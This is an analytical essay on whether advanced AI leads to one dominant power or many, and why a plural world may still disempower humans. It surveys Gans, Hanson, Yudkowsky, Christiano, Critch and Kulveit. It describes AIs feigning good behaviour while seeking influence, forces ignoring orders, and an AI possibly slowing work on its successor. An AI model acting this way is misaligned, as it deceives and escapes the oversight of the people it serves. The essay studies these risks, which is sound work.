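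If the teams could overrule every member, they would amount to a singleton, however many AIs, companies and cultures remained. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs design a joint successor as a shared authority that is supposed to keep the peace, but it serves the AIs' goals instead of people's.

### Would an AI hold back from seeking power?

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2017) gives an economic reason why an AI might not try to take over. Its model begins with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, in a "jungle" economy where the strong can take everything from the weak and nobody can form alliances. If this AI is stronger than any person and always has a use for more resources, it takes everything.

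Gans then makes strength costly. The AI chooses a strength y between 0 and 1, where 1 is the strength of the strongest person, so as to maximise

∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

Here f(s) is what people of strength s own, and c(y) is the cost of reaching strength y. The integral adds up the possessions of everyone weaker than the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people own 100 units spread evenly across all levels of strength. If the cost is 30y², more strength always brings in more than it costs, and the AI takes everything. If the cost is 80y², the AI stops after robbing the weakest five-eighths of the population.

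The result reverses if an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and if gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. This specialist would be stronger than its maker and would seek power for itself, so it would take the maker's resources too. The maker therefore faces the same control problem as humans do, and never switches the specialist on. It can safely create research AIs, which have no power and would not create a power-seeker for the same reason. Since the maker can't seize resources, it has to trade for them, and people end up no worse off.

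Gans considers two ways this could fail. The maker might give the specialist the goal of handing over everything it seized. He replies that the specialist could never be sure its work was finished, and would keep gathering power in case it was needed again. Or an AI might improve itself without creating a separate AI, and keep its original goals. Gans doesn't settle whether this is possible, but accepts that if it is, the danger returns.

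Today's AI development doesn't fit Gans's assumptions well. Developers train general models that get better at programming, persuasion and hacking together, so nobody has to build an AI that specializes in gaining power. Shulman's copies also avoid the problem because they start with the same goals as the original. Gans's argument applies better to an AI helping to train a successor whose goals might differ from its own. Such an AI might have good reason to slow the work down or report a problem.

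The argument also requires betrayal to be almost certain. If the prize is as large as in Yudkowsky's example, where an AI can trade for 10 or take 1,000, creating the specialist is worth the risk even when it is very unlikely to be loyal. Progress in alignment would weaken an AI's reason to hold back if it could use the same methods on the AIs it creates. Finally, Gans's model has only one AI. In a world of many, an AI that held back would be safe only if all the others did too, and each might build a power-seeker because it feared that another was about to.

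### What could hold a balance

*Paths to singleton* points out that conquest is expensive today partly because the most important resource is often the other person, whose skills a conqueror can't just take. An AI, however, could copy itself onto captured computers and use them as well as their previous owner did. Its targets could make their hardware and software useless to anyone who seized them, and other AIs could punish aggressors. But an AI that specialised in attack might defeat a richer one that had spent little on defence, so even peaceful AIs might have to arm.

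The balance depends heavily on how much stronger than its victim an attacker has to be. Suppose ten AIs each have a strength of 10, and an attacker needs at least 1.5 times its victim's strength. Everyone is safe until one AI reaches 15. If it then gains all of a victim's strength, it has 25 and can take the others one at a time. Before that first conquest, the nine other AIs have a combined strength of 90 and could stop the attacker by joining forces, but each would prefer to leave the fighting to the rest. If attackers need three times the victim's strength, no conquest is possible until one AI reaches 30. If victims can destroy all they own before losing it, conquest removes a rival but adds nothing to the attacker's strength.

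States might try to keep the balance by sabotage. Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), under the name "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that sought dominance through AI could expect its rivals to disrupt the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, attacks on its data centres. This could work only if rivals noticed the project in time and could reach it. Large data centres are easy to find, but software improvements aren't, and several months of rapid progress might pass before outsiders knew.

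Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that a military power that expects a rival to become able to take over the world has reason to destroy that rival first. This would be true even if the technology it feared turned out to be impossible. Deterrence by sabotage is therefore most stable when the attacks are limited and each side knows what would provoke one.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that a period of rapidly shifting power between nations can't last long. If one nation gained a decisive strategic advantage, it would probably use it to secure its own future before the advantage passed to another. The period could end with one dominant power, several stable powers or an existential catastrophe, so a peaceful balance wouldn't be guaranteed even if no nation won.

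An agreement to share power would be easier to reach before anyone is clearly ahead. If two countries each have an even chance of winning everything, both might accept a guaranteed half, since most people value the first half of the world's resources more than the second. Once one country has won, it has little to gain from sharing. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

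### Many minds under one owner

Some recent arguments for a plural future concern the number of AIs rather than the number of independent powers. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects many AIs because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware can grow only so fast, and competitors are closely matched. If an AI's ability were the square root of its number of chips, for example, 100 chips could run one AI with an ability of 10 or 100 AIs each with an ability of 1. The 100 smaller AIs might be more useful for many purposes. But one company or state could own them all, and they could all be copies with the same aims.

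Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the picture of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong" in its most basic assumption. They reason partly from earlier major transitions in evolution, but those transitions support Shulman as much as they support the critics of the singleton. Single cells joined into bodies, and insects into colonies, and both kinds of group act largely as one towards their rivals, even though a body has trillions of cells.

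### Conditions for a lasting plurality

How easily AIs can defend themselves probably matters most. If defence is much easier than attack, an AI that misses a breakthrough can stay independent while it copies the new method. If attack is much easier, even equally matched AIs have reason to strike first, and leaked methods won't save the victims. Nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will favour attack or defence. In cybersecurity, for instance, it helps attackers find flaws and defenders repair them.

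Leaks still help rivals whose AIs are good enough to use the leaked information. The rivals also need their own chips, energy and armed forces. Ten companies that compete in the market but depend on one government would be a single power in a war.

Better verification could make a world of many AIs either more or less likely to last. It would make limited treaties possible, such as a ban on certain weapons, but it would also make mergers safer for the AIs involved. Bostrom similarly suggested in 2005 that surveillance and lie detection would make a singleton easier to form and that cryptography might make it harder. He also thought that a catastrophe could build support for a singleton, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. Preventing major wars between AI powers may therefore help keep those powers separate.

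The danger would shrink permanently if technology stopped improving while several powers were still strong, because there would be no second transition left to win. Distance would also help, since an order or an attack would take at least ten years to reach a colony ten light years away. For this reason, Shulman expected ems that wanted a singleton to try to form one before they spread through space. But the end of technological progress and the settlement of distant space are both probably a long way off. Until then, a world of many AIs would depend on defences and agreements that have to keep working as AI improves.

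## Why many competing AIs need not be safe for humans

People could lose control of their future to several AI powers even if those powers stayed independent of each other for centuries. Much of the early case for an AI disaster relied on a singleton, so an argument against a singleton can look like an argument that people will be safe.

### The missing premise

The mistaken inference has two premises and a conclusion:

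1. If one AI with the wrong goals took over the world, the result would be a disaster.
2. One AI is unlikely to take over the world.
3. Therefore an AI disaster is unlikely.

The conclusion could be false even if both premises are true, because neither premise covers a world in which many AIs hold power. The argument needs a further premise that disaster is also unlikely in such a world. Disaster here means humans permanently lose the power to shape their future, whether or not they die.

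The total chance of disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(one) × P(disaster if one) + P(many) × P(disaster if many)

Hanson's case against the singleton is reassuring only to people who already think that a world of many AIs would be fairly safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with a singleton and 20 per cent with many AIs. If Hanson persuaded someone to lower the chance of a singleton from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, their estimate of the total chance of disaster would fall only from 23 per cent to about 20 per cent. If the chance of disaster with many AIs were instead 1 per cent, the same change of mind would cut the total from about 6 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

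All four combinations of one or many powers with human success or failure are possible, though not equally likely.

| | Humans keep their influence | Humans lose their influence |
|---|---|---|
| One power | One system governs the world, and 80 per cent of the population can vote to change its rules | One AI takes over and turns everything, including people, into paperclips |
| Many powers | Companies and states use AIs that do what their users intend and are as capable as any others | Rival AIs each try to get the most clicks for a different website, and people can't compete with any of them |

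### Who makes the inference

Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), a set of comments on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report about power-seeking AI, contains a version of this argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, thought that a misaligned AI would appear in a world already full of other capable AIs, which would help people keep it in check. He compared such an AI to China, which he considered badly misaligned despite its being kept in check by other countries, even with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He argued that society keeps Amazon in check too. He thought that predictions of an AI takeover tended to assume one AI far ahead of all others.

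Carlsmith replied that his report didn't assume this. No single human rules the world, and people and institutions restrain each other, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to them. He feared that humans could end up in the chimpanzees' position. The website AIs in the table are his example of how that might happen while the AIs kept competing with each other.

Carlsmith thought the missing step was to show that people and the tools they control would stay competitive. People might do this by building AIs that were obedient and as capable as any others. Failing that, they might rely on other advantages, such as control of computer chips, good cyber defences and existing armies. He thought those advantages would at best help for a while if AI kept improving.

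Aschenbrenner also found it implausible that many different AIs would all fail in the same way. Carlsmith answered that if nobody knew how to align advanced AI, that would be an obvious common cause of failure, and that the AIs would not have to cooperate. This is a good reply, although some developers would probably do better at alignment than others, which might leave people with a few reliable AIs to defend them.

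### Hanson's view of descendants

Hanson usually doesn't infer that many competing AIs would be safe for humans, because he expects humans to lose their central place even if things go well. In Quillette, he described how AIs could peacefully come to own a growing share of the world's wealth if they were more patient than people, more productive, or better protected from theft. Humans might live comfortably but "no longer be at the center of running our civilization".

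He thinks fast cultural change would have a similar effect without AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he wrote, "Our default future was never going to be aligned", and he expected the pace of change to rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so. At fifty times the present pace, a person would live through 1,500 years of change between the ages of 30 and 60.

Hanson had given his reasoning for this view in "Two Visions of Heritage", a 2008 post in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He used "heritage" to mean the designs of cells and minds and the habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. Competition produced these gradually, and they contain values as well as methods, so he expected values to keep changing as the heritage grew. He contrasted this with a view he attributed to Yudkowsky, that a small team of geniuses builds an AI that reinvents everything and rules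 forever as the team wishes. Yudkowsky said that this did not represent his views "even poorly".

Yudkowsky asked Hanson which changes in values he would consider a disaster, and which good things he expected to survive even if almost nobody valued them. Hanson gave one example of a change. Ems might be only mildly upset at dying if recent copies of them lived on, which didn't seem terrible to him. He added that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. That doesn't answer the question, because an accurate forecast can still describe a terrible outcome.

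Hanson gave a fuller answer in a second Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He uses "genes" to mean whatever determines how we and our descendants behave, and argues that for at least ten thousand years most of these genes have been in culture rather than DNA. He says developers are giving AIs human traits such as laughter, friendship and respect for law so that the AIs can live among people, and that the AIs will tend to pass those traits on to the AIs they build. He therefore counts AIs as our descendants and calls it "a huge evolutionary mistake" to fight them for being strange.

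He compares fearing AI to arguing that nobody should be allowed to leave Earth because space colonists will one day outnumber the people on Earth and perhaps kill them. He thinks this is a mistake because there are no space colonists yet, and the future populations of Earth and space would both descend from people alive now.

The comparison is a fair criticism of hostility towards AIs simply for being AIs. But people on Earth could want the colonists to agree to some rules before they left, and in Hanson's own model of colonisation, things might go very badly without any. Evolution also doesn't determine what people should want. People who use contraception, for example, choose to have fewer children than they could. And Hanson's definition can't settle how much AIs will inherit from humans, since an AI trained on human writing might know a lot about friendship and still care only about getting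 clicks.

Most people die before their great-grandchildren run the world, but AIs could displace people in the middle of their lives. Hanson accepts that fast change could bring living people into conflict with more powerful descendants.

### Yudkowsky's fear of a world without global rules

Yudkowsky was even further from thinking that many powers would be safe. In "Singletons Rule OK", another post from the 2008 debate, he called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent".

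He argued that if many agents could each attack any of the others, they would waste enormous resources on defence, and that if nobody enforced property rights in space, they would race to seize it, as in Hanson's model. He also feared that a sadist might own a star system and torture vast numbers of captive minds there, with nobody able to rescue them. He argued that any future that successfully prohibits slavery or child abuse must have some way to stop people from using their computing power for either.

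No country now legally allows one person to own another, and states achieved this without a world government, so shared laws and pressure between states can do some of what Yudkowsky wanted. But millions of people are still in forced labour, and inspecting a distant star system would be far harder than inspecting a factory.

Yudkowsky also had a plan in case no AI could improve fast enough to take over. Uploads could set up a constitutional "operating system" for their world, with a majority vote controlling its most basic rules. He thought a good future needed at least some stable rules that applied everywhere, even if it didn't need a singleton.

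Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose which kind, but he was wary of the war it might take to create one. Both he and Yudkowsky thought that people could lose control in a world of competing powers. Hanson regarded this loss of control as a normal part of history, while Yudkowsky wanted to prevent it.

### Disasters without a single culprit

Christiano describes two ways this could happen in *What failure looks like*, a 2019 post about what to expect if developers never learn to make AIs that try to do what people intend. The first arises because AI is better at pursuing goals people can measure easily. For example, a police force can reduce the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging complaints, and AI would find more ways of doing both. Investors might see their wealth grow on paper while AI advisers manipulated them into thinking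 they were influencing the world. People would correct the worst measures for a while, but society would eventually become too complicated for them to do this without relying on AI.

In the second, some AIs seek influence for themselves and behave well as long as that helps them gain it. Society comes to depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then start a chain of failures. Humans might also lose control quietly. For example, generals might one day find that their automated forces ignore an order.

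The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a more detailed story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in 2021. He calls it the production web:

1. Researchers publish a new algorithm, and competing companies use it to sell software that can do a manager's job.
2. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry automates.
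3. Highly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade with each other and with robot factories. Together they can soon operate without any outside suppliers, and they retire their human workers on generous terms.
4. Each company's AI pursues something close to maximum production. People get plenty of cheap goods. The companies stop using banks because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a record of their transactions.
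5. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Courts can't easily find any harm, because prices are low.
6. People finally realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs.
7. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humans die out.

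In another version, regulators demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then grow rich by relaxing their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries either copy them or lose importance. Critch wanted to show that the outcome might be much the same no matter which people, firms or AIs took each step. If so, fixing or shutting down one company would achieve little, because others would take its place.

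Some of Critch's readers objected that companies like these must already be misaligned in the ordinary sense. They argued that if a company's AI did what its shareholders wanted, it would warn them about the oxygen shortage and spend money to prevent it. Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. A board might tell its AI to stop checking in before each decision because the meetings slowed the company down, while wishing every other board would keep theirs.

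A company loses more ground to its rivals by being slow than by being generous. Suppose two companies of equal size earn a return of 100 per cent a year, and one reinvests everything while the other gives 1 per cent of its returns to people. After a century the first is only about 1.65 times as large as the second. But a company that waits a day for human approval of decisions that its rivals make in a minute could fall behind very quickly. Critch's story is therefore most plausible for decisions that people can't supervise without slowing them down, and less plausible as an explanation of why rich companies would let everyone starve.

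A disaster in a world with many powers could also be sudden. Critch imagines two countries that each use AI to watch for attacks and have promised to retaliate with everything they have. One system raises a false alarm, and the resulting war kills everyone. Putting a person in charge of the final decision might not help if that person had orders to trust the system.

### Institutions that no longer need people

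In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain more generally why institutions might stop serving people. People influence institutions partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because institutions need them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies mostly make what people want because people have money, which most people get by doing work that companies need.

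If AI replaced that work, the economy could gradually serve human wants less, even if no AI plotted against people. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, the milder version, people stay rich but lose their share of economic power, like the retired humans in Hanson's em economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

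Carvalho, who worries more about the small elite that might own the AI, describes three processes that could greatly increase the harm:

- **Concentration.** As AI companies take over other industries, they gain the power to punish a country or a competitor by cutting off its access to AI.
- **The end of mutual dependence.** Governments and the rich no longer need ordinary people as workers or soldiers, so they have little reason to pay for schools or a basic income.
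- **Falling human ability.** People invest less in learning skills that machines already have, and find fewer successful people to learn from, so they become easier to replace.

He notes in a footnote that only the first process depends on the leading companies being protected from competition. This is particularly relevant to Hanson's argument because a thousand small AI companies in fierce competition could still make workers and soldiers unnecessary.

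The second process has some historical support. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after relying on millions of them to fight. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes from their citizens are often autocratic. But Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one, so strong institutions can survive after a government stops needing its citizens' money.

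Carvalho also thinks output might shrink. This is harder to accept, because AIs good enough to replace people should be able to produce at least as much as people did. Output could still shrink if the AIs' owners produced only for themselves and let the rest of the economy collapse.

### Would people notice and correct course?

Shareholders can respond to such changes by replacing managers, customers by boycotting companies, and voters by electing governments that tax or restrict AI. Hanson complains that people "basically voted no" to nuclear energy about fifty years ago and more recently did much the same with genetic engineering. His examples are good evidence that voters can stop a profitable technology.

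The countries that restricted nuclear power lost fairly little by doing so. France built far more reactors than its neighbours and did not come to dominate them. But Christiano expects a country that held back AI to fall rapidly behind, economically and militarily. He also doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed something had gone wrong, since people would be getting richer and the early signs would look like ordinary lobbying.

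Kulveit and colleagues add that the ways people could correct the problem would weaken together. For instance, people might use the state to protect their economic power, but AI companies would be spending their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Laws passed while companies and governments still need people would therefore have a much better chance than laws passed later. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating the world's work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, the AIs could stop them from reversing the change, and almost everyone doing anything, counting the AIs, would oppose a reversal.

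What such laws should cover is also less clear than it would be with a single dangerous AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. It concludes that much of the work would be managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

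Hanson makes a different objection to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He sees nothing in economists' research on agency costs to suggest that agents collect larger rents the more their intelligence exceeds their employers'. Someone who hires a plumber, for instance, may understand nothing about pipes and still pay a reasonable price.

However, the plumber's customer can compare quotes, read reviews and go to court. Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, replied to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019) that people can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AIs. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, found that the models in the economic research rarely include agents cleverer than their employers, and that small changes in a model's assumptions can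 change its results. The research therefore gives little support to either side. Humans could lose influence even without large rents, since AIs that were paid fairly and saved more than people did could end up owning most of the economy.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. This is a real weakness, because mass unemployment could cause unrest, or leave companies with too few customers to pay for new data centres, and AI development might stall while people still had the power to change direction. However, they might use that chance only to get the economy growing again.

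### The opposite mistake

Not every singleton would be a catastrophe, either. Yudkowsky pointed out that some possible AIs, given the chance to rule the world, would not kill or starve anyone, or even tell people how to live. The voting system in the table would also be a singleton.

Such a system would still need careful design. Requiring 80 per cent of the votes for any change would stop a narrow majority from abusing the system, but it would also let just over 20 per cent of voters block necessary changes. If uploads or AIs could vote, whoever made the most copies of themselves might win every election. These dangers are serious, but the system's founders could limit them by giving it only a few powers. A world authority that could only prevent wars and protect people's property might leave humans with more control over their lives than Critch's world of competing companies would.

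## Whether the singleton picture misdirects safety work

If a world of many AIs could also go badly for people, safety researchers need to prepare for it too. Hanson thinks most of them have prepared instead for a world dominated by a single AI. He complains that too many people treat that world as the normal case, that they started work before they knew enough to do it well, and that talk of a contest with one winner makes such a contest more likely.

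### How much attention the singleton gets

In his 2022 Overcoming Bias post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson wrote that he didn't mind groups with "small relative budgets" exploring unlikely scenarios, but objected that so many people who take the distant future seriously assume a local explosion by default. In 2019 he had told AI Impacts that roughly a dozen researchers might be enough to keep asking whether it was time for more, and that he could justify about a hundred if their work also advanced subjects such as decision theory. He was more concerned that AI risk took up so much of the attention of the many thousands of people who think about the future without doing research.

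Hanson's rule was to divide effort among scenarios roughly by probability, with something extra for extreme consequences. He gave a local explosion less than a 1 per cent chance and Yudkowsky gave it more than 10, so they would differ more than tenfold over how much attention it deserved. The rule doesn't account for how many people already work on each danger, though one more researcher may do more good on an unlikely danger that nobody studies than on a likely one that thousands study.

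Bostrom's *Superintelligence* introduced many people to AI risk, and only one of its 15 chapters is about multipolar scenarios, which supports the complaint. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, wrote in *Superintelligence 17* that this small share probably didn't reflect a consensus that a singleton was more likely or more important. She listed the choice between one superintelligence and many as a question that still needed research.

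Specialists had moved away from that emphasis before Hanson's 2022 post. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021) asked 135 safety and governance researchers how likely various scenarios were to be the cause, supposing AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and 75 replied. Their median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five named scenarios, and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". One of the five was the sudden takeover that most readers remember from Bostrom's book, and 69 per cent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for it since entering the field, though some may have done so only because they had come to expect another disaster first.

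AI researchers in general fit Hanson's description even less. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threats were not the main answer. His complaint therefore applies only to the much smaller group that works on such threats.

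That group's priorities have since shifted again, though not towards Hanson's competitive world. Many of its members still fear a singleton, but one controlled by people. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, 43 of 59 respondents wanted more effort to go into the risk of "AI-enabled human takeover", in which people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards putting less into the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, mostly because of those who expected AGI after 2032.

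The respondents were attending a summit on existential risk, and one commenter estimated that the people invited represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. The commenter also noted that the organisers had given attendees memos arguing for more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

### What researchers actually study

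Researchers' opinions about scenarios may have little effect on their daily work, so it is useful to check what they publish. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 per cent were about better ways of training models on human feedback, and 24 per cent were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. None was mainly about the safety of interactions between AIs. DeepMind had published work on such interactions, but not specifically on their safety. The count also leaves out unpublished research.

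Later evidence is similar. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined company papers up to March 2025 and found them concentrated on testing and alignment, with research on agent safety "notably absent". Multi-agent safety accounted for only 45 of the 2,328 safety papers that the three largest machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026.

Hanson is therefore right that researchers have neglected a world of many AIs, but the singleton picture may not be the reason. A company trains and sells one model at a time, so it tests one model at a time. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) do blame the assumption that general AI will first appear as one system, but this is a much weaker assumption than the belief that one system will rule the world.

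The largest area of safety work assumes something close to Hanson's view of progress. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) calls this area "iterative alignment", meaning repeated adjustment of current models to improve their output, and estimates that it employs more than 500 people. The review lists "things are generally smooth" among the assumptions behind the work.

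Funders have started to put money into multi-agent research. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (June 2026) announced up to $10 million for it, jointly with several other funders. The announcement says that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation, and it asks for simulated marketplaces, studies of how groups of agents fail, and ways to monitor agents after release. At $200,000 per researcher, the full $10 million would pay for 50 people for a year, about a tenth of the number working on iterative alignment.

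### Would it have been better to wait?

Hanson gives two reasons for his advice on timing: people have usually learned to control a technology by studying how it works in detail, and money invested now will pay for more research later. At a return of 5 per cent a year above inflation, $1 million becomes about $2.7 million in 20 years and more than $130 million in a century. He applied the same reasoning to people, telling AI Impacts that "you only want to build up a field just before you want to use" it. He also worried that if experts raised the alarm too early, the public would ignore them when the danger became real.

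In the comments on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, one reader thought Hanson had a good argument if AI was a century away, and mentioned that the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky gave a one in three chance that AI would not transform the world this century. Another replied that the remaining two in three chance was easily enough to make AI the most important issue in the world. Hanson answered that an early arrival would not justify acting now unless there was also something useful to do, and doing it was worth more than investing the money.

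Kokotajlo asked Hanson to respond to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about gradual progress in AI. Hanson read it and asked why anyone should work now to prepare for such a world. Kokotajlo replied that he had never finished the story, and that the catastrophe would probably come in 2027 or 2028. The advice to wait therefore depends heavily on how quickly trouble could follow an apparently harmless stage.

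Hanson's advice also depended on his forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away. Between 2019 and 2026, a 5 per cent annual return would have turned $1 million into only $1.4 million. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia rose more than thirtyfold by late 2025, but few charities would have put all their reserves into one company. Saved money also can't quickly buy experienced researchers. The leaders who met in February 2026 broadly agreed that the field was short of talent, not funding. If a research field takes ten years to build, Hanson's own rule implies that work on one for the agents of 2026 should have started in 2016.

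Some early work proved useful. As Delaney and colleagues note, researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, and it also made AI systems more helpful. Christiano and others published an influential version in 2017, years before ChatGPT, after testing it on video games and simulated robots. That counts against waiting, but it supports Hanson's preference for concrete systems, because the researchers had working programs to experiment on. Another proposal, in which two AIs argue and a person judges, dates from 2018, but Delaney and colleagues thought it was still too undeveloped in 2024 to help with the AI systems then in use.

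As of 2026, Hanson's reasoning supports doing a great deal of safety work. He wanted to see how AIs do tasks where losing control of them would matter, and AI agents now write software, use websites and occasionally break into other companies' computers. Developers still publish little about how they test these agents. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of the agents in a recent index came with safety documents specific to that agent.

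His preference for concrete cases is still good advice on what to study, but an AI that can't fool its testers provides little evidence about one that can. If AI research keeps accelerating, developers might have only a few months to study the first kind before they build the second. Some research therefore has to concern systems that don't exist yet.

### Can talk of a race cause one?

Hanson made his argument about side effects in "Total Tech Wars", a November 2008 post. Every new technology makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone can describe it as a conflict, and can describe that conflict as a total war, in which the other side will accept nothing short of complete victory. He wrote that a total war exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". People who believe they are in one stop sharing, suppress dissent and put everything into winning.

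He thought large technological changes were especially easy to see this way. A big change makes the outcome of a contest less certain, which gives hope to those who are behind and frightens those who are ahead. Companies that expect their rivals only to seek profit will buy from them and depend on them, which gives them more to lose from fighting. Companies that expect a war will avoid such ties. He added that governments had wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overestimated the advantage of being first.

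Hanson admitted the danger could be real. If computers were already cheap when one group made the last discovery needed for brain emulation, that group might become enormously rich and try to turn its wealth into military power. He asked only that people have good evidence before they treat the development of a particular technology as a war.

Yudkowsky answered that the stakes came from the technology itself. He thought that AI naturally gave one project the option of taking over, and that avoiding this situation would take special effort. "We're just there", he wrote. He argued that having the option didn't mean using it, and he objected to the word "war" for a project that had not hurt anyone. He also said he had tried to reduce conflict by proposing coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more carefully. He thought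 rival projects could unite behind that goal more easily than behind one founder's politics. Hanson replied that a plan to build an AI that takes over the world still sounded like a declaration of war on everyone else.

An example with invented numbers shows when each of them would be right. Two companies can each develop AI carefully or race. If both are careful, each gains 10. A company that races gains 6 whatever its rival does, and a careful company whose rival races gains nothing. Being careful is then the better choice only if a company thinks its rival is at least 60 per cent likely to be careful too. Talk that lowered this estimate from 70 to 50 per cent would start a race that neither company wanted, and calmer language could prevent it. But if racing against a careful rival were worth 20, because the winner could take over, each company would do better to race whatever it expected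 its rival to do, so calmer language could not prevent the race.

The history of the AI companies gives Hanson's argument some support. Delaney and colleagues note that wanting to reduce large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for founding each of the three leading developers. In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in general AI and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. People who feared what others would do with AI therefore helped create several competitors. Nobody can say how much slower progress would have been otherwise, since falling computing costs and large profits would have attracted companies anyway.

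Warnings can also encourage cooperation. In 2026 chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced the statement in his newsletter. Its signatories asked for a way to slow down together, even though their companies are still competing, because they fear that AI could advance faster than people can understand or control it.

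### Work that matters with one AI or many

Hanson was puzzled that so many experts rejected Yudkowsky's extreme scenario but still considered AI risk urgent. Their best answer is that each AI has to behave as intended, no matter how many there are. A company that uses AI to run its accounts needs to know whether the AI is lying, even if ten other vendors sell equally capable AIs. Christiano, who expects gradual progress, does alignment research because he fears that people could lose control without any single system taking over.

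Tomašev and colleagues, who want much more attention to groups of AIs, accept this point. They describe a "patchwork AGI", in which agents with different skills can together do what none could do alone. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, while a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. General ability could emerge in such a network without any developer having built a general AI, and people might not notice at once. Even so, they include baseline safety for each agent as one of their four proposed layers of protection, alongside market rules, monitoring and regulation.

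The proposal would keep agents' markets separate from the open internet and the financial system, and have people check important actions before they take effect. This would be costly for businesses that want agents to act quickly in the real world. The layers of defense also have to fail independently. If four layers each missed one attack in ten independently, only one attack in 10,000 would get through all four, but if a shared weakness made them all miss the same attacks, one in ten would get through.

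Some research does depend on how many AIs hold power.

| Work | If one AI gets far ahead | If many AIs stay close together |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model deceives people | Must succeed before the lead becomes decisive | Needed for every widely used model |
| Choosing values for an AI that will govern the world | The central problem | Little direct use |
| Proving that an AI will keep its goals as it rewrites itself | Essential, because nobody could correct a mistake | Useful, but other AIs might contain some failures |
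| Rules for identity, contracts and liability among AIs | Little use | Essential |

In 2008 Yudkowsky gave most weight to the second and third rows. He wrote that he saw no way to build a friendly AI unless programmers who understood intelligence deeply designed one whose changes to itself were provably safe. Hanson agreed with part of this in "Stuck In Throat", posted the day after "Total Tech Wars" began the exchange. He wrote that if a project's AI could explode in ability within a week and nobody could stop other projects from trying, the only reasonable strategy would be to try to be first with an AI whose goals were known and carefully chosen. But he doubted that such an explosion would happen, and asked whether an AI's makers could slow its growth near human level to check its goals.

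The number of AIs also affects how good alignment has to be. An AI that will rule forever needs nearly perfect goals, while a flawed AI among equals might do only limited damage before its owner replaces it. A researcher who expects many AIs can therefore reasonably work on methods that are only fairly reliable, as long as the AIs don't all fail at once.

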